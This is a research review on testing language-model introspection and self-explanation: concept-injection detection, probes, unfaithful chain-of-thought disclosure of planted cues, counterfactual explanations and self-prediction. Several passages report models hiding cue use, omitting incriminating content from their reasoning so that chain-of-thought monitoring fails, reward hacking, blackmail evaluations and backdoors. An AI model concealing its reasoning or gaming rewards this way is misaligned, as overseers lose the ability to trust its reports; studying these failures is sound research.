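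These successes may not require much access to the model's own computation, because the location is easy to find in the activations. After OLMo 3 32B had trained on 8.4 billion tokens, about 0.15% of the main stage of its pretraining, Rubin and colleagues' probe was already right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still no better than guesses.

Some information about which sentence was altered exists before any training. In a model with random starting weights, a probe found the altered sentence in 37.2% of trials, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. In a separate test with untrained networks, stronger injections and no question, a probe 256 tokens after the list was still right 21.5% of the time, compared with 10.9% without an injection. The trace comes from the way a language model passes numbers from one token to later ones.

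The released model's score of 89.6% depends on injecting at layer 0, with a vector four times as long as a typical activation. When the researchers used the same strength at layer 6, the score fell to 37.7%, while the probe still reached 83.1%. They had chosen layer 0 because it gave the model's best score in a search. Anyone who tested only one of these layers would have either greatly underestimated the model's ability or missed how narrow it is.

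The type of vector made less difference. At layer 6, the model found 42.8% of the sentences with concept vectors and 32.6% of those with random ones. It was largely locating disturbances whether or not they meant anything, which agrees with the view that detection doesn't depend much on content.

The study shows that a base model can locate a disturbance. It doesn't show that the model could explain its ordinary reasoning, which leaves no such obvious trace in a known place. It also doesn't establish which signals the model uses, a problem that Tang and colleagues exposed by overwriting neurons. Rubin and colleagues cite a similar gap in Ferrara, where probes recovered information about an intervention even when the models' verbal reports were unreliable.

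### Signals that sampled answers miss

If a model has the information but answers "no", a researcher who reads only its answers will conclude that it detected nothing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues designed an experiment to look for such cases. As a language model processes a conversation, it stores some of its results for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. The researchers injected a concept only while the model processed the first turn of a fixed conversation, then removed the injection and asked about it in the second turn. The injection had not changed the text and was no longer active, so any evidence of it had to come from the stored results.

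At first, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. A researcher sampling answers would need about 20,000 from each condition for this difference to reach twice its standard error.

The researchers then applied the logit lens, which treats the activations at an intermediate layer as if they were the final ones and converts them into word probabilities. On injected trials, the probability of "yes" began to rise around layer 48 of 64, approached 100% near layer 60, and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found the same pattern in trials where their models had denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on control trials. Injection had the opposite effect on factual questions whose answer was "no", so a general lean towards "yes" can't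 explain the result.

When a word becomes likely at layer 60 and then disappears, it doesn't count as a report because the model never says it. It still shows that usable information can be present inside a model that answers with a denial. Scoring sampled answers is the way to find out what a model will tell its users, but a test of whether it can detect interference should also use the logits, if they are available.

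The right prompt can elicit some of this information. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's study. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and only 0.8% without one. The results from other prompts make it doubtful that the document taught the model how to introspect. The most accurate of their 24 combinations asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and replaced the document with meaningless filler text. It reached 84% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

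They also asked Qwen to choose the injected concept from a list of nine. Under the best prompt, the answers carried 1.66 bits of information about the true concept, out of a possible 3.17. Accuracy ranged from 99.9% for "programming" and 89% for "death" to zero for "cats" and "bread". The researchers read these choices from a layer near the end of the model, not from its final answer. Lederman and Mahowald object that the earlier injection may have made some words more likely without the model recognising anything. The multiple-choice format can't distinguish this effect from recognition, since both would lead to the same choice.

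### How a "yes" comes about

Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma gets from the injection to its answer. They used a separately trained tool that breaks each layer's activity into features, which are recurring patterns that often correspond to a recognisable topic or function. One group, the "gate" features, makes the model more likely to answer "No". Gates are most active when there is no injection and become less active when a vector pushes the activations far enough in either direction. A much larger group, the "evidence carriers", responds to injections and reduces the gates' activity. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on many of the same gates.

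The researchers tested this by changing the gates directly. When they reset the gates on injected trials to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model's ability to name the concept, measured after the researchers had written "Yes" for it, fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. They also did the reverse, copying the gates' low values from injected trials into runs without an injection. The model then claimed a detection in up to 25.1% of trials, because the part of the network that normally produces "No" had been switched off.

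This mechanism is harder to dismiss than a push towards "yes". For 23.3% of the pairs of well-detected concepts, the model reported an injection both when the difference between the two concepts' vectors was added and when its exact opposite was. If a single direction in the activations were responsible, reversing the vector should have turned a detection into a denial. The length of the vectors didn't explain detection either, which counts against the simple threshold rule that Singh and colleagues describe. Still, like the gate heads in the ten-position task, this mechanism doesn't settle whether the model monitors itself.

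Zou and colleagues traced that task to attention heads, while Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head mattered much. However, one task required a position as the answer and the other a yes or no. Lindsey's results also suggest more than one mechanism. In the experiment where Claude accepted a forced word as one it had intended, injection worked best just over halfway through the model, and injecting at the layer that was best for detecting thoughts had no effect.

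Post-training strongly affects the yes/no answer. The base version of Gemma claimed a detection in 42.3% of control trials and at about the same rate in injected ones. Macar and colleagues followed the same question through the training stages of OLMo 3.1 32B. After fine-tuning on example replies, the model's detection rate was 11.5 percentage points below its false-positive rate. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely than the other. After DPO, the false-positive rate fell to nearly zero and the detection rate was 9.8 points above it. When Macar and colleagues did their own training runs, shuffling which reply counted as preferred removed nearly all of the benefit.

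This finding seems to conflict with Rubin and colleagues' result that a base model could locate altered sentences without any post-training. Perhaps pretraining gives the model the information, and preference training teaches it when to say "no". Macar and colleagues think post-training also builds part of the mechanism, because the gates responded much more weakly in the base model. The two studies used different questions, models and injection settings, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

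Training can also suppress reports. When the researchers removed a direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. In another test, they trained a single added vector on examples of correct reports and denials. For concepts that weren't in the training examples, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points without adding false positives. Gemma's ordinary score is therefore a poor measure of how much it could report. But the vector was trained on exactly this task, and the researchers think it mainly made the model more assertive.

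The answer format can also suppress detections or produce false ones. Gemma detected fewer injections when the prompt required a "Detection: Yes/No" reply, though Qwen3 235B did not. When the prompt called for a scene in which an AI reports its internal state, Gemma also claimed injections on control trials, where nothing had been injected.

### Injected thoughts and suggested ones

A model that correctly answers "yes" could have noticed a change to its activations, or only that something about the trial is unusual. In Lindsey's design, the two always occur together. Singh and colleagues separated them with a third condition, which they call "gaslight". At the start of the prompt, they tell the model that it is obsessed with, say, sushi and must bring it up in every response. They then ask the usual question about injected thoughts, without changing the activations.

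Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought on these trials when they were given only the two usual answers. Gemma reported no injections on ordinary controls and 10.9% of the real injections, but it reported an injection on 48.5% of the gaslight trials.

Those answers are partly the fault of the question. A model that has just read that it can't stop thinking about sushi must say either that someone injected a thought or that nobody did, and the first may seem closer to the truth. The fairer test is one in which Singh and colleagues added "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. In one version, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

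| What happened | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Prompt about a concept | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

On injected trials, the model usually reported that something was wrong, but it attributed the problem to the prompt almost as often as to the injection. When it reported either kind of manipulation, it chose "injection" 52% of the time on injected trials and 38% on gaslight trials. The difference was small, and results varied a great deal between concepts. The other models and prompts tested, including those that had passed the ordinary test, also failed to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation reliably.

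Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When they told Qwen falsely that someone had retrained its weights towards a concept, it did about as well as when they correctly described an injection. The model seems to detect an irregularity and take the explanation for it from the prompt. A "yes" is therefore poor evidence that a model knows someone has tampered with it. The results are still evidence of privileged access, because nothing in the text of an injected trial reveals the irregularity. Singh and colleagues add that the three-way test doesn't test self-monitoring either, since a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from.

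### When the text gives the answer away

Some studies test reports about activations without injecting anything. In an experiment that Singh and colleagues re-examined, Ji-An and colleagues measured a model's activations along a chosen direction as it read short sentences about moral behaviour, and labelled each sentence according to whether the measurement was high or low. The model then saw a list of labelled sentences and had to predict the label of a new one. Since the labels came from the model's own activations, success looked like evidence that it could read those activations.

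But the labels may also be predictable from the sentences alone. For example, it is wrong to tell a crying baby "I hate you" but not "I love you." If the measured direction separates right from wrong, the model can learn the labels by judging whether the behavior in each sentence is wrong, without reading any particular activation.

Singh and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they shuffled the moral labels before training the probe that defined the direction. The new direction was still a property of the activations, but it no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the more common label. This drop isn't conclusive on its own, because an arbitrary direction may be harder to learn from examples even for a model with some access to its activations.

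In the second test, Singh and colleagues compared the model's predictions with an input-only baseline. For directions found without moral labels, they trained a probe on just the initial representation of the words, before the model had processed them in context. The probe matched or beat the model's own predictions, so the original results don't require access to deeper activations.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study of conflicting beliefs by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. In that study, a prompt might claim that the capital of France is Rome, which conflicts with the model's stored answer, Paris. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly each answer appeared in the model's activations, sorted the measurements into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. Singh and colleagues gave their probe only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with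 no sign that a conflict existed.

| Model and belief measured | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, known fact | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, contradicting claim | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, known fact | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, contradicting claim | 42% | 50% |

These scores show that the names alone contain enough information to reach the model's score, perhaps because well-known places behave differently from obscure ones. They don't show that the model used the same clues as the probe, or which of the two is better at the task, since the probe had a larger training set and the model saw only 30 examples. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a better version of either experiment might still require privileged access. Its labels would have to change when the activations change and the text stays the same, so that a predictor with only the text could do no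 better than chance.

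## Testing explanations of why the model gave an answer

Suppose a model rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's low income as the reason. To check that reason, a researcher has to change something, usually the application, and see whether the decision changes.

A model can state its reasons in three ways that are easy to confuse. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before it answers. It becomes part of the model's input, so it can help cause the answer. A post-hoc explanation is one that someone requests after the answer, too late to affect it. In a structured statement, which can come before or after the answer, the model says which factors on a fixed list mattered, or how much. It must cover every factor on the list and can't add others.

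A post-hoc explanation may omit something that was in the chain of thought. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' reasoning. The Qwen models almost always followed them. When asked to explain its answer, Qwen3 235B often disclosed the inserted sentence if it was plausible, but only 17.9% of the time if it was extreme.

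An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks this down into several requirements. Each stated step must affect the answer, so a step is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. The answer must also depend on the stated steps and not on something else. Suppose a question about a triangle comes with the false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. If the model shows thorough-looking working but copies 32 from the hint without mentioning it, the explanation is unfaithful. A faithful explanation must include every critical cause, though not every computation. Barez and colleagues also ask for sound reasoning but concede that it isn't strictly necessary, since a model can accurately report bad reasoning.

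### Planting a cue

A common test gives the model a reason that the researcher knows about and checks whether the model mentions it:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Pick a different, wrong option at random. Ask the question again with a cue that points to it, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the trials in which the model switches to the cued option.
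4. Check whether the model's text says that the cue influenced it. The share of trials in which it does is the disclosure rate.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations justified whichever answer the model had given and never mentioned the pattern.

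In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of cue on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a cue had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When further training led models to exploit such cues more often, they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

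Young ran a similar test on 12 open models. The five written cues changed the answer in 10,276 of 29,880 trials, and disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young suggests possible reasons for the difference: his cues were more explicit, the model may have changed since Anthropic's test, and his judge counted more replies as disclosures. Disclosure rates therefore depend on the cues and the scoring rule as well as the model.

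Changing only the scoring rule can reverse a finding. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge of whether the reasoning depended on the cue. A second procedure counted any telltale phrase, such as a mention of what the professor believes, as disclosure and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| What the cue said | Disclosure, Claude as judge | Disclosure, phrases then panel |
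|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Models disclosed the professor's opinion more often than any other cue under one rule, but second least often under the other. A model that writes "the professor says C, but I should check" has mentioned the cue without acknowledging that it affected its answer. Qwen3.5 27B ranked seventh of the 12 models with Claude as judge and first under the other procedure. The panel also saw only 4,000 characters of each chain of thought, so it could have missed some acknowledgments. One model's chains of thought were typically several times that long.

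The results also depend on which text researchers score. In a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the cue in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the influence and suppress it. But nobody had asked the models to list their influences in the answer, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. The gap does show that a user who sees only the answer will usually learn nothing about the cue.

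A low disclosure rate can also overstate how unfaithful a model is. Some models would have switched to the cued option without the cue, and were then right not to mention it. Young asked each question without a cue only once, so he can't tell how often this happened. A second run without the cue would provide a control. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider option C first and find a fact that supports it, and the model might then choose C because of that fact. An explanation that cited only the fact would be incomplete by Barez and colleagues' criteria, but the steps it gave would be real. It would still mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the professor's opinion had mattered.

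*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that planted cues mislead better models less often. This leaves fewer trials to score, and those trials may be unusual. Monitoring a chain of thought has become less dependable for other reasons too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading it.

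### Removing a factor

The researcher can also start from the model's stated reason. If the stated reason for refusing a loan is low income, the researcher raises the income, leaves everything else unchanged and asks again. An approval supports the explanation. A second refusal is harder to interpret. The applicant's income and debts may each have been enough to cause a refusal, so changing either one alone would make no difference even if both contributed. The same thing can happen inside a model. Barez and colleagues give the example of deleting "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working on the square root of 144. The model still answers 12, perhaps because it can reach the answer another way.

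Changing a value is usually better than deleting it, because the model may react to the oddness of an application with no income listed. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues more generally that tests that alter the input, for instance by removing the words an explanation cites, do not suit self-explanations. It also notes that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse. Researchers should therefore record the original answer before asking for an explanation.

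Whole inputs are easier to remove cleanly than single words. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested ten models that accept images as well as text. In one task, the model named a film's genres from the plot summary and poster. It also predicted which genres it would have named from each alone. The researchers then gave it each input alone. If only the plot led to the original answer, they counted the plot as decisive.

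| Task | Claim | How often models implied it | How often it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres from plot and poster | Only the plot was enough | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| Film genres from plot and poster | Neither was enough alone | 14.3% | 38% |
| A property of a function, shown as text and as an image | Either was enough | 92.6% | 80.9% |
| Maximum flow through a network, shown as text and as an image | Either was enough | 88.3% | 54.6% |
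| Driving questions from two sets of cameras | Either was enough | 41.3% | 59.3% |

These percentages compare totals rather than individual answers, so even equal figures would not prove a model was right about any particular film. In most rows, the models overestimated how much they could do with one input.

The researchers also ran the test in the other direction. They withheld one of the two inputs and asked the model what it would answer if it had both. The model had to name an answer rather than say whether its answer would change, because yes/no replies can shift with the wording of a question. When the researchers then supplied the missing input, the answer for the films changed in 70.1% of cases in the median combination of model and condition. The median rate of predicted change did not exceed 9.6% on any task. Answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of 80 combinations.

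The 70.1% includes small changes, because adding a single genre to the list counted as a different answer. The prompt also told models to repeat their current answer if the missing input would add nothing, which may have discouraged them from predicting a change. When the researchers removed this instruction for two of the models, the median rate of predicted change on the films rose from 10.3% to 32%. Across all the new wordings, actual change still exceeded predicted change in 52 of 64 comparisons, so the wording explains part of the gap but probably not most of it.

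### Asking for the weights as numbers

Removing a factor shows whether it mattered but gives only a rough idea of how much. In the experiment with random preferences about flats, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for the weights as numbers. They fine-tuned both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 imaginary agents, including a Macbeth who chose between flats and a Thor who chose between refrigerators. Each agent had five weights between −100 and 100 and picked the option with the higher score:

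score = Σ_i w_i x_i

Here w_i is the weight of an attribute and x_i is the option's value on it, rescaled so that attributes are comparable. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of −60 and natural light a weight of 40. A flat with values of 1.0 for ceiling height and 0.5 for natural light scores −40, while one with values of 0.2 and 0.1 scores −8. He takes the second flat, which is darker and has lower ceilings.

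The models trained on 50 of each agent's choices and then made 50 new ones. Plunkett and colleagues used the new choices to estimate the weights the models were applying, and these estimates correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended weights. In separate conversations, the researchers told the models to imagine making a choice but report only the weights, so the models could not work out the weights by looking back at their own decisions.

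Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models in reporting by fine-tuning them on the correct weights for half the agents, and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models' reports about new agents, for whom the models had to use whatever preferences they already had.

| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, before practice | 0.54 | 0.50 |
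| Trained preferences, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and a correlation of 0.74 means they account for about 55%. The true agreement may be somewhat higher, since estimating five weights from 50 choices adds noise. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

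Without any of this training, the original models reported weights that correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with those of the trained models, so common sense can't explain the reports about trained preferences. It could still explain the reports about existing preferences, which are likely to resemble what most people want. For these, practice may have taught the models to turn a reasonable guess into a number rather than to observe their own choices.

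Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge a deeper objection, that fine-tuning may have taught the model its choices and its reports separately. Morris and Plunkett later described this problem as causal bypassing. The use of characters makes it especially plausible here. Someone who reads 50 of Macbeth's choices may conclude that he dislikes high ceilings, and a model could store the same fact in training and recall it when asked, without observing its decision as it happens. To tell recall from observation, a researcher would have to change the weight the model gives to an attribute such as ceiling height, without training it on new choices, then see whether the weight it reports also changes.

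### Asking what would flip the answer

A model can also explain a decision by saying what would have reversed it. Suppose it predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease. A researcher asks what would have to change for the prediction to be low risk, and the model proposes a pressure of 110. To test this, the researcher enters 110 in a new conversation, where the model can't see its earlier prediction. If the model now predicts a low risk, the explanation is valid. But it may not be very informative if, for example, the prediction would already have changed at 128, since the proposed pressure is then 18 points lower than necessary.

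Measuring this overshoot requires knowing where the prediction changes. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used three simple tasks with two to four features each. They had seven models make a prediction for every combination of feature values, fewer than 2,000 per task, and could then look up the closest case that would flip any given prediction.

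When the researchers asked for any change that would flip the prediction, the models usually found one, but it was often extreme. OpenAI's o3 was right every time, but it proposed the largest house in the data in 46% of cases when asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million. On average, its proposals overshot by between 16% and 50% of the full range of the data, depending on the task. Almost anyone could guess that the largest house is expensive, so these answers are weak evidence of how o3 judges prices.

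When asked for the smallest change, the models made the opposite error and often proposed changes too small to flip the prediction. On the task of predicting income from age and education, the share of proposals that flipped the prediction fell from 97.1% to 36.3%, averaged over the models. The proposals that did flip it were close to the decision boundary. Across all the tasks, the models found the smallest change that would work 14.9% of the time, compared with 2.9% when they weren't asked for the smallest one.

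Unstable predictions don't explain the failures. The researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed proposals failed under every wording. Counting only successful flips would therefore have given these models excellent scores under the looser instruction and hidden their inability to identify where their predictions changed.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found that larger models did better. They asked ten open models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own classifications would change. Each doubling of model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the rate of successful flips. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues saw no clear benefit from greater ability, but their open models all had at least 27 billion parameters, while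 the smallest in the newer study had about one billion. Changing "terrible" to "great" is also much easier than locating a threshold, and it would flip almost any reader's judgement, so a successful edit need not involve self-knowledge. Researchers could check this by having another model write the edits and seeing whether they work as well.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to name the main evidence for its classification before editing the text. The edits became smaller and closer to the passages people had marked as important, but they flipped the classification less often. Someone who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less faithful ones.

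### Predicting answers to altered questions

If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case, which researchers call counterfactual simulatability. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested this on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Another model, the predictor, saw a question and the tested model's answer, then predicted the tested model's answer to a related question, once without the explanation and once with it. The related questions came from real records that differed in at most two features, such as two patients of different ages. Using real records avoids the odd cases that deleting words can create.

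The researchers divided the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible:

gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A_with and A_without are the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they achieve 30% of the possible gain (6 of 20 percentage points). A negative result means the explanations misled the predictor.

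Mayne, Kang and colleagues found gains for all 18 models, from 11% to 37%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The best explanations corrected about a third of the predictor's errors. Averaged over the models, the gain was 42.8% for diabetes predictions but only 6% for moral dilemmas. No explanation could have made the predictions perfect, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3 32B, even a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have reached a gain of only 77.8%.

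Some explanations misled the predictors. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, even though the principle it had cited implied going straight.

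The researchers tested whether the explanations contained anything specific to the model by replacing each one with an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a larger gain in every family, by 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 and up to 4.3 for GPT-5. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could supply. The remaining benefit was small but consistent, and it appeared even for Gemma, which had no hidden chain of thought to draw on.

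Mayne, Kang and colleagues see this remainder as evidence of privileged access, but their comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that it can't be derived from a model's inputs and outputs. The other model was explaining its own matching answer and didn't draw on the tested model's other choices, as a better-informed outsider could. The comparison also can't show that a model observed its decision. If a model has learned that age matters greatly for heart disease, that learned association can shape both its prediction and its explanation, so the two will agree.

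In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations helped both human participants and two models acting as judges to predict a model's answers. For the judges, reasoning written before the answer (a chain of thought) was no more useful than an explanation requested afterwards (post-hoc), even though a chain of thought can help cause the answer. The weaker judge's accuracy rose by 30.2 percentage points with a chain of thought and 31.5 with a post-hoc explanation, while the stronger judge's rose by 14.9 and 15.6.

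### Explaining an algorithm

An explanation can predict behaviour perfectly and still misdescribe how the model works. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal features that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to answer questions, including 36 + 59. As Barez and colleagues summarise the result, the model ran ordinary calculation in parallel with something like a lookup table, in which one feature stood for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

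Anyone who believed that explanation would predict 95, along with the model's answer to every other sum it gets right. The explanation would do very well on a test of simulatability because both methods give the same totals. Barez and colleagues class such explanations as incomplete rather than false, which is too lenient if nothing in the model's computation corresponds to carrying a one.

The same work included a trigonometry problem with a planted hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, as if it had calculated forwards. The trace showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and picked an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. Removing the hint could have shown that the answer depended on it, but not that the model had chosen an intermediate step to fit. Finding that out required access to the activations, and Barez and colleagues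 caution that such detailed tracing methods are often hard to apply on a large scale.

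## Testing a model's predictions of its own behaviour

Behaviour is much easier to check than the workings behind it. If a model predicts that it would abandon a correct answer in 10 of 100 conversations when the user objects, a researcher can run 100 such conversations and count how often it does. This needs no access to activations, so it works on commercial systems too. The count only estimates the model's true rate, so researchers need many runs before they can call a prediction wrong. If a model gives in 6 times out of 20, for example, its measured rate is 30%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

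A model's accurate prediction of its own behaviour may reveal nothing about its internals. A model that predicts it would answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France could be relying on the fact that almost every model would. Nisbett and Wilson's observers likewise matched people's reports using only general knowledge. A study therefore needs to compare the model's predictions with an observer's, and what it can conclude depends heavily on what the observer knows.

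### Predicting a single answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, recorded how a target model answered many prompts, then fine-tuned it to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second word. They fine-tuned a different model, the observer, on the same record of the target's behaviour. The target predicted its own answers better than the observer did. Its predictions were also calibrated, and they changed when the researchers changed its behaviour.

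Both models had learned from the same record, so the target seems to have drawn on something else. It may have worked out its answer internally and reported the second word, without representing its own states. Song, Mahowald and Hu object that models with different training data may also differ in what they learn easily, so the observer could do worse for reasons unrelated to introspection. They add that the models needed fine-tuning to show strong signs of introspection, which leaves open whether ordinary models can introspect.

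Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, repeated this kind of training on four models, using 30,000 examples. Besides asking the models to predict single answers, they tested whether the training helped the models predict how often they would behave in a certain way across many situations.

| Model | Accuracy on single answers | Accuracy of always giving the commonest answer | Correlation of stated rates with behaviour |
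|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% before, 73.6% after | 43.2% | 0.18 before, 0.19 after |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% before, 70.2% after | 42.6% | 0.13 before, 0.20 after |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% before, 64.7% after | 38.7% | 0.03 before, −0.03 after |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% before, 71.4% after | 38.4% | 0.02 before, 0.04 after |

The training clearly taught the models to predict their individual answers, but it hardly improved their descriptions of their general tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation, which they have not tested. When a model processes a prompt, its activations already contain information about the answer it will give, and training can teach it to report that information. But no single forward pass contains the rate at which the model behaves a certain way across hundreds of prompts.

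### Describing a tendency that researchers trained in

Fine-tuned models can sometimes describe a general tendency in their own behaviour. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour but never described it. Some models learned to make risky or cautious economic decisions, and others learned to get the user to say a certain word. In another experiment, models that had learned to write insecure code could produce statements such as "The code I write is insecure".

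That statement is a free-form self-report. The researchers also studied backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Models could sometimes identify whether they had a backdoor, a question with two possible answers, even when the trigger was absent. By default, they couldn't produce the trigger itself in free text. The two answers require different information, so these results don't show that closed questions work better. A model may have learned that its behaviour is conditional without being able to state the condition.

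Betley and colleagues also trained models to follow different policies when playing different characters, and the models attributed each policy to the right character, so fine-tuning had not just made them describe everyone as, say, fond of risk. But the result doesn't rule out causal bypassing. An outsider who read the training examples could also have written "The code I write is insecure". A good observer baseline would be to give a different model some of those examples, or some of the trained model's answers, and ask it to name the tendency.

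Giving a model one strong tendency also makes the test easier than most practical uses of self-report. A developer is more likely to want to know in which of 50 situations an ordinary model will misbehave most often.

### The same question about "you" and about AI agents

Blandfort and Pawar tested ordinary models on this harder question, using nine evaluations of behaviour, including demographic bias in decisions such as loans, lying under pressure, blackmail by AI agents, and reward hacking. Reward hacking here meant choosing an answer the model believed was wrong because it earned more points. The 12 model entries were six small to mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), with each frontier model entered twice, once with reasoning and once without.

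The researchers divided each evaluation into conditions and measured how often the model showed the behaviour in each. Each prediction method gave a rate or a ranking for the conditions, and its score was the correlation between its predictions and the measured rates. A method that gave the same prediction for every condition scored zero. The researchers chose the settings for each method on one part of the data, wrote down their main claims, and then scored the methods once on the rest.

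In the sycophancy evaluation, a condition is one subject from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The model answers 20 questions in the subject, and the user then insists that a different option is right. If the model answered 16 correctly at first and abandoned 4 of those, its rate for that subject would be 25%.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers asked in how many of 100 such situations it would change its answer, and it said 0% for every subject. Since these answers don't rank the subjects, they have no defined correlation with its behaviour. In the case the researchers illustrate, asking how often "a capable AI assistant" would give in also produced 0%. When Llama saw the exact questions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.20. The average rates of the other models, which the researchers obtained without asking Llama anything, correlated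 at 0.37. With only 23 subjects in the test, the gap between 0.20 and 0.37 could easily be chance, so the averages over all models and evaluations are more informative:

| Information given | Whom the question was about | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | "You" | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Descriptions of two situations to compare | "You" | 0.22 |
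| The model's measured rates in other conditions | "You" | 0.19 |
| The same rates, shown to a different model | The model under test | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | "You" | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each asked about itself | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Nobody | 0.53 |

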